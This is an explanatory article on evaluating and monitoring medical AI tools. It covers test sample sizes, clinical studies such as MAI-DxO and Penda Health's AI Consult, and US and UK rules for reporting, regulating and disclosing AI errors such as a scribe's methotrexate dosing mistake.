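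The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and in medical tests they often aren't. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, which gave 1,100 tasks in total. A model that gets one version of a case wrong is likely to get the others wrong too, and the correlation between results on the same case was between 0.5 and 0.85. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 plus 10 times the correlation, so the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated ones. A test with no failures would then be compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 2 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if all the tasks were independent.

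The trials must also resemble real use. If a model gives the wrong dose only when a patient mentions an earlier prescription, and no test question mentions one, the failure will not appear even in 15,000 trials. Red teams can partly make up for this by deliberately looking for such conditions.

Larger tests are expensive if experts have to mark them. At five minutes per answer, 15,000 answers would take 1,250 hours. Automatic marking is much cheaper. The software that Wu and colleagues used agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). It could still miss some errors for the same reasons that the models it marks make them, so experts would need to keep checking samples.

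### Better results from Microsoft

Some tests now favour the AI by a wide margin. Microsoft announced a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* on 22 October 2026. In the study, the system had to ask for information step by step, as a doctor does, and decide which questions and medical tests were worth the cost. Within MAI-DxO, several AI "doctors" suggest diagnoses, challenge one another and agree on an answer.

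Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site inews24, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22 per cent without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

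The system was not given all the facts at the start, which answers one objection to exam-style tests. The result is strong evidence that AI can work out a difficult diagnosis better than the doctors in the comparison. But those doctors were generalists. Park cites the technology site TechCrunch, which pointed out that a real hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team.

The study can't show how often the system would harm patients because it measured diagnoses and estimated costs in a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that this "did not establish patient outcomes". A simulated case supplies the requested fact, but a patient may forget it or misunderstand the question. A correct diagnosis can also come with a wrong dose. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, on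 a study with real patients, which should provide better evidence.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar point about another study in *Science*. He praised the paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, but noted that the task was to offer a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management".

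### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real visits. It studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes in the background, but the clinician makes every decision. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

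From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
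|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

We can also use these figures to estimate how often clinicians made errors without AI. Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits is a fall of 5.5 percentage points. If that is 16 per cent of the original rate, clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits. The same calculation gives treatment errors in more than half of visits. Testing an AI tool on its own would not measure the benefit of catching some of the errors clinicians make.

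AI Consult also avoids some of the difficulties that patients had with chatbots. Its users have medical training, and they don't have to know what to ask because it reads the record itself. It checks for omissions, such as missing vital signs, instead of producing a plan that might contain them. The results don't contradict those of Bean and colleagues, because the two studies tested very different ways of using a model.

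The evidence that patients benefited is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than two in five visits had a follow-up response. The physicians rated the visits from written records, so some of the improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

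Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. The AI group had more than 20,000 visits, so this is more reassuring than any small test, provided that staff noticed and reported every injury. An audit before the trial was much less informative. Staff checked 99 responses from an earlier version of the tool and found none unsafe, but by the rule of three, up to 3 per cent could still have been unsafe. Clinicians used that version in about 60 per cent of visits, and Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so the audit couldn't rule out about 18 unsafe responses a day.

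### Systems change after the test

A test measures the system as it was at the time, and the provider may change it later, as happened with Tessa. The conditions in which a model is used can also affect how useful it is. AI Consult was fast enough in Penda's tests, but once many clinicians used it at the same time, its advice often arrived too late. Penda discovered this only by watching clinicians at work. Its engineers rewrote the software during the first month of the rollout and cut the average response time to below three seconds.

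The developer of one clinical tool that Wu and colleagues tested said it was updating its system and asked them to repeat the test. Results also changed with the instructions given. A prompt that asked for complete advice improved the general models' results but worsened those of the clinical tools. A hospital that adds its own instructions to a well-tested product therefore cannot rely on the published score.

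Research also takes time, and models can become outdated before the results appear.

| Study | Systems tested | When | How current are the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | Superseded models; published about 16 months later |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | Superseded model |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Early 2026 | The product may have changed since |
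| Wu and colleagues | 20 general models and 4 clinical tools | Mostly May and June 2026 | Fairly recent, though newer models now exist |

Newer models probably know more medicine and may ask better questions, so the exact percentages from 2024 shouldn't be applied to them. Bean and colleagues leave open whether people also use newer models better. The benefits that Korom and colleagues found were also measured with an old model, and a newer one could do better or raise more false alarms.

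Penda's software has a "shadow mode", in which the AI reviews real visits and records its advice without showing it to clinicians. Penda used this to compare its two groups. A hospital could run a new version in the same way for a few weeks before releasing it, and look for dangerous advice in thousands of real cases without exposing any patient to it. The hospital would still have to watch what clinicians did once they could see the advice.

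## How do hospitals and health regulators learn of AI errors?

Even a hospital that monitors its AI tools closely may depend on staff to report errors. Suppose an American hospital's AI scribe records a weekly dose of methotrexate as a daily one, and the doctor signs the note and prescribes from it. A pharmacist questions the dose before the patient takes any. This protects the patient, but the scribe may be making the same mistake in other notes and at other hospitals.

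Her report could go to four places, including a patient safety organisation and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A patient safety organisation is certified by the US government and collects reports from many hospitals in confidence. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software.

| Who could receive the report | What they could do with it | Must the hospital send it? |
|---|---|---|
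| The hospital's safety team | Search other notes, warn staff or pause the scribe | Depends on the hospital's policy |
| The scribe's provider | Find the fault and repair it for every customer | Only if the contract requires it |
| A patient safety organisation | Compare it with reports from other hospitals | No |
| The FDA | Look into the product, if it is a medical device | No |

### Where a report gets lost

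Many errors are never reported because nobody notices them. Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre at MedStar Health that studies how people use medical technology, described a simulation in which doctors used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75 per cent of the doctors missed it. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes his conclusion that people are generally poor at this kind of vigilance.

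Staff also leave many known problems unreported. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites US government inspector data suggesting that about half of patient safety events and harms go unreported, and gives complicated forms and fear of blame as reasons. Near misses are probably reported even less often, since a pharmacist who can correct a dose in one minute has little reason to spend ten on a form.

If she does fill it in, she may not mention AI, because she sees a doctor's name on the prescription and would naturally report a prescribing error. Ratwani says that front-line staff often attribute a problem to something other than the AI that caused it. Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke Health's programme for evaluating AI, says that staff and patients may not even know that AI is influencing care.

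The incident report form may have no field for AI, so the safety team has to search the written descriptions. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) searched Pennsylvania's statewide database for events involving AI. This kind of search can find only reports in which the person reporting suspected AI and said so.

Finally, a report that names the scribe may not identify the version. The scribe's provider may have built it on another company's model, and either company could have updated its part since the visit. An exact date and time would let the provider work out which version wrote the note, if it has kept its logs.

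These losses multiply. Suppose a hospital's AI tools make 100 dangerous errors in a year and doctors miss 75, as in the simulation. If 20 of the 75 harm a patient, staff might report ten. If three of those reports mention AI, the safety team hears of three errors out of 100. The 20 and the three are invented, and real figures could be better or worse. But a hospital that received three reports would be wrong to conclude that its tools had made only three errors.

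### What Duke and MedStar do

Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, some of which summarise notes or write to patients. It is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so that staff can mark an event as involving AI. It has also opened an inbox for problems that don't seem to be safety events, such as a tool that disrupts work. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports and work with the people responsible for each tool to find the cause.

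MedStar's reporting system has a similar option, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" that is "not going to catch a whole lot". He still thinks hospitals need it as an immediate precaution. MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools, modelled on the Leapfrog Group's test of hospitals' decision-support software. The Leapfrog Group rates hospitals.

Ratwani is right about the flag, because it works only when the reporter already suspects AI. Regular tests don't depend on that suspicion, although they can miss rare errors and unusual patients. A hospital could improve the flag by filling it in automatically. If its systems logged every use of AI, as the MedLog proposal recommends, the reporting form could list each tool that had contributed to the patient's record that month, with its version. A pharmacist who noticed a wrong dose could then report it without having to suspect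 AI.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, now gives clinicians a small incentive to record AI errors. One improvement activity that counts towards their 2026 performance scores is recording "AI-attributable events", including near misses, and documenting the cause and a plan for each. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, the definition covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. This includes simple allergy alerts, but a hospital could argue that it excludes an AI scribe that only writes notes. Counts from different hospitals may therefore not be comparable.

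The fullest US guidance for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. It asks hospitals to treat an AI error or near miss like any other safety event by recording it internally, telling the provider where appropriate, and sending details without patients' names to a patient safety organisation or another independent body. If the tool is a regulated device, it asks them to use the FDA's channels too.

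The guidance also tells hospitals to discuss, before signing a contract, who will monitor the tool, and to arrange for the tool's provider to warn them of updates that might call for an unplanned check. Those warnings would help with the missing version number. The guidance recommends checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools that only help with paperwork. A scribe could easily be classed as a paperwork tool, even though a wrong dose in a note can turn into a prescription.

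All of this is voluntary. The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer "blinded" reports, which conceal the hospital's identity, because they want hospitals to share problems without fear or a new regulatory burden. A blinded report must still include the product, version and settings, or it will be of little use to anyone else. The Joint Commission has since launched a certificate for responsible use of AI, which the trade magazine 24x7 also describes as voluntary.

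### ECRI's network and survey

In August 2026 ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI explicitly. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology free of charge since 1972. Staff can now report a suspected AI error whether or not it reached a patient, so the error the pharmacist caught would qualify.

ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. The pharmacist therefore gets an answer from someone who may have seen the same fault elsewhere, which many internal systems don't provide. If ECRI's staff identify a danger, they can publish a hazard report for manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI also runs a separate patient safety organisation that has more than 8 million reports of all kinds.

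With the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31 per cent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Respondents encountered AI scribes more often than any other AI tool.

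Nine per cent of 124 is about 11 people. ECRI doesn't describe its sample as random, and even if it were, the true share could be from about 5 to 15 per cent. People who had encountered an AI error may have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, safety leaders mostly hear about errors from reports, so they would have missed any that staff didn't notice or report.

The percentages also count respondents rather than errors or patients, so a hospital with one bad note in 100,000 and a hospital with one in ten could each contribute a single "yes". The survey does not confirm that anyone was harmed, because nobody checked whether the outputs were wrong, and an error can affect a decision without hurting anyone. Its most useful result may be that 35 per cent of respondents were unsure, because a hospital would expect these people to know.

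### When must someone tell the FDA?

US law has required reports of medical device failures since long before generative AI. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out different duties for manufacturers (for an AI product, the provider) and for the facilities that use the devices.

| Who | What happened | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
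| Manufacturer | An event that needs urgent action to protect public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A malfunction that injured nobody | Nobody, though it may tell the FDA | None |
| Doctor's office | Any of these | Nobody | None |

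A manufacturer must report when its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, even if the cause hasn't been proven. It must also report some near misses, which the EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents does not cover. If the scribe were a device, its manufacturer would probably have to report the mistaken daily methotrexate dose, since the same mistake could kill another patient.

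But the 30 days start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, and the hospital has no duty to tell it about a malfunction that injured nobody. The manufacturer may therefore never learn of a near miss that it would have to report. A small doctor's office has no duty to tell the manufacturer even about a death.

### The tools that fall outside the rules

Even the manufacturer's duty probably wouldn't apply to this scribe. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) reproduces the list, which includes software for a health facility's administrative support, and software for certain electronic patient records if it isn't meant to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only writes up what people said could well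 fit one of these descriptions.

Software that advises clinicians can be exempt too. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must meet all four of these conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional
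- the professional can check the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its approach to the third condition. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis. If the same software analyzed the scan itself, it would be a device.

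These distinctions depend more on the software's purpose than on the damage an error could do. The fourth condition also assumes that a professional who can check the advice will do so effectively. The doctors in the simulation could check the drafts, yet they missed three-quarters of the errors.

This exemption covers only software for professionals, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that a company sells to diagnose patients. A general chatbot may still fall outside the rules, because under US law, as under EU law, that depends on the provider's intended use, and OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment.

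The FDA's device reports can therefore reveal very little about generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found that by June the agency had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, and apparently none that use generative AI. In March the FDA gave RecovryAI's generative application for patients "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review.

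The government must publish a report on the safety of the exempt software every two years. The 2024 edition found more benefits than risks. It drew partly on adverse event reports up to July 2024, but the device rules don't require makers of exempt software to file any, so a small number of reports is weak evidence of safety. For the next edition, the FDA asked for comments by 13 August 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

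### What the FDA was considering in 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper changes no rules, and it states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The central idea in the FDA's request for feedback on generative AI medical devices is that the agency might accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale if somebody monitors it more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of monitoring under discussion: repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for a decline in performance. The FDA also asks how a manufacturer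 should detect that another company has changed the model inside its product.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the existing rules fit badly because they require a manufacturer to check a device again after changing its design, while a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, and notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this kind of trade for other devices, even though its guidance allows it. Congress has separately told the agency to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use.

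Replacing some of the evidence required before sale with monitoring afterward is reasonable for a product that nobody can test fully in advance, but it makes gaps in reporting more serious. The FDA can't rely on hospitals to report near misses when they have no duty to do so.

Much of the argument is about who should monitor the tools. *GenAI*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In an earlier letter, the American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 members, asked for monitoring standards for vendors, scaled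 to risk, and asked the FDA to make the January exemption for single recommendations permanent.

In an earlier round of comments, the device makers' trade group MDMA argued that a "locked" model, which doesn't change by itself, may need no monitoring after it goes on sale, according to MedTech Dive. That is too optimistic for generative AI, because a locked model can start to fail when its instructions, the hospital's patients or the documents it retrieves change. The hospitals have the stronger case about who can repair a model, but they can't hand over all the monitoring, because only they can see what happened to the patient.

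### The same error in Britain

A British hospital would have a clearer place to send the pharmacist's report. If a scribe uses generative AI to summarise the conversation, NHS England, which runs England's health service, asks hospitals and family doctors to use one that is registered as a medical device. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also regulates devices, and its Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about them from staff and patients. The manufacturer of a scribe registered as a device is also subject to the device-safety rules.

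Registration doesn't prove that an AI scribe is accurate, because manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices generally assess their own products before registering them. The pharmacist would also still have to realise that a scribe had written the note. But once she did, she could report the error to a regulator that clearly covers scribes, and the regulator could compare her report with others about the same product. The US could gain much of that benefit by accepting reports on scribes without requiring approval before sale.

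### Who pays for an error?

Whether a vendor fixes a reported error depends partly on who pays for the harm. Ratwani points out that contracts for electronic patient records typically contain a "hold-harmless" clause, in which the hospital agrees not to make the vendor pay for harm connected with the product. He sees the same pattern emerging with AI, helped by state rules that put the burden on hospitals.

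Suppose an AI scribe's dosing error costs hospitals $1 million a year in payments to patients, and the scribe's provider could fix it for $200,000. If the hospitals pay the full amount, the provider gains nothing directly from the fix. If the provider had to pay 30 per cent of the claims, the fix would save it $300,000 a year. A provider that pays none of the claims may still fix the error for fear of losing customers, but only if the customers find out about it.

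The clause affects hospitals as well. A hospital's records of an AI error can be used against it in court, just as an AI company's can, and the hospital can't pass the cost of a later claim to the provider. US law generally keeps reports to a patient safety organisation out of malpractice cases, which is one reason to report errors there. A complaint to the provider doesn't automatically get the same protection, although the provider is the one that can repair the fault.

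Ratwani wants hospitals and vendors to share responsibility for the safety problems they contribute to. That would give both a reason to prevent errors, but it could also lead them to argue about each one, with the vendor blaming the doctor who signed the note and the hospital blaming the scribe. Specifying in the contract who keeps the logs would reduce such disputes. There seems to be no study of whether hospitals with hold-harmless clauses report fewer AI errors, so the argument for changing those clauses is based on incentives.

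### Does anyone have to tell the patient?

A hospital that would have to pay the whole of any claim also has a financial reason not to tell a patient that software contributed to an injury, and the patient may have no other way to find out. MedTech Dive reported that a speaker named Cordovano told the FDA's advisers on digital health, "We have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care." She cited a survey in which about 91 per cent of patients wanted to know if AI played a part in decisions or messages about their care. The advisers agreed that it may be important for patients to know when they are using a generative AI device.

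Existing duties to tell patients about AI cover only some cases. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend telling patients when AI directly affects their care, "when appropriate", and seeking consent where relevant. California requires health facilities to label messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. That exception depends on reviewers catching errors, but it removes the label from the kind of message in which doctors missed most of them.

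In England, a separate legal duty of candour requires healthcare organisations to tell patients about incidents that cause significant harm, apologise and give a truthful account. Some US states, including Pennsylvania, require hospitals to tell patients in writing about serious events. These duties apply even when software caused the error, but they do little for a patient if the hospital never connects the injury with an AI scribe.

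A near miss usually falls below the threshold for these duties, so the hospital might not have to tell the methotrexate patient anything. It should still tell her, because although the pharmacist corrected the prescription, the patient may have gone home with a printed visit summary, drafted by the same scribe, that still tells her to take the tablets every day.
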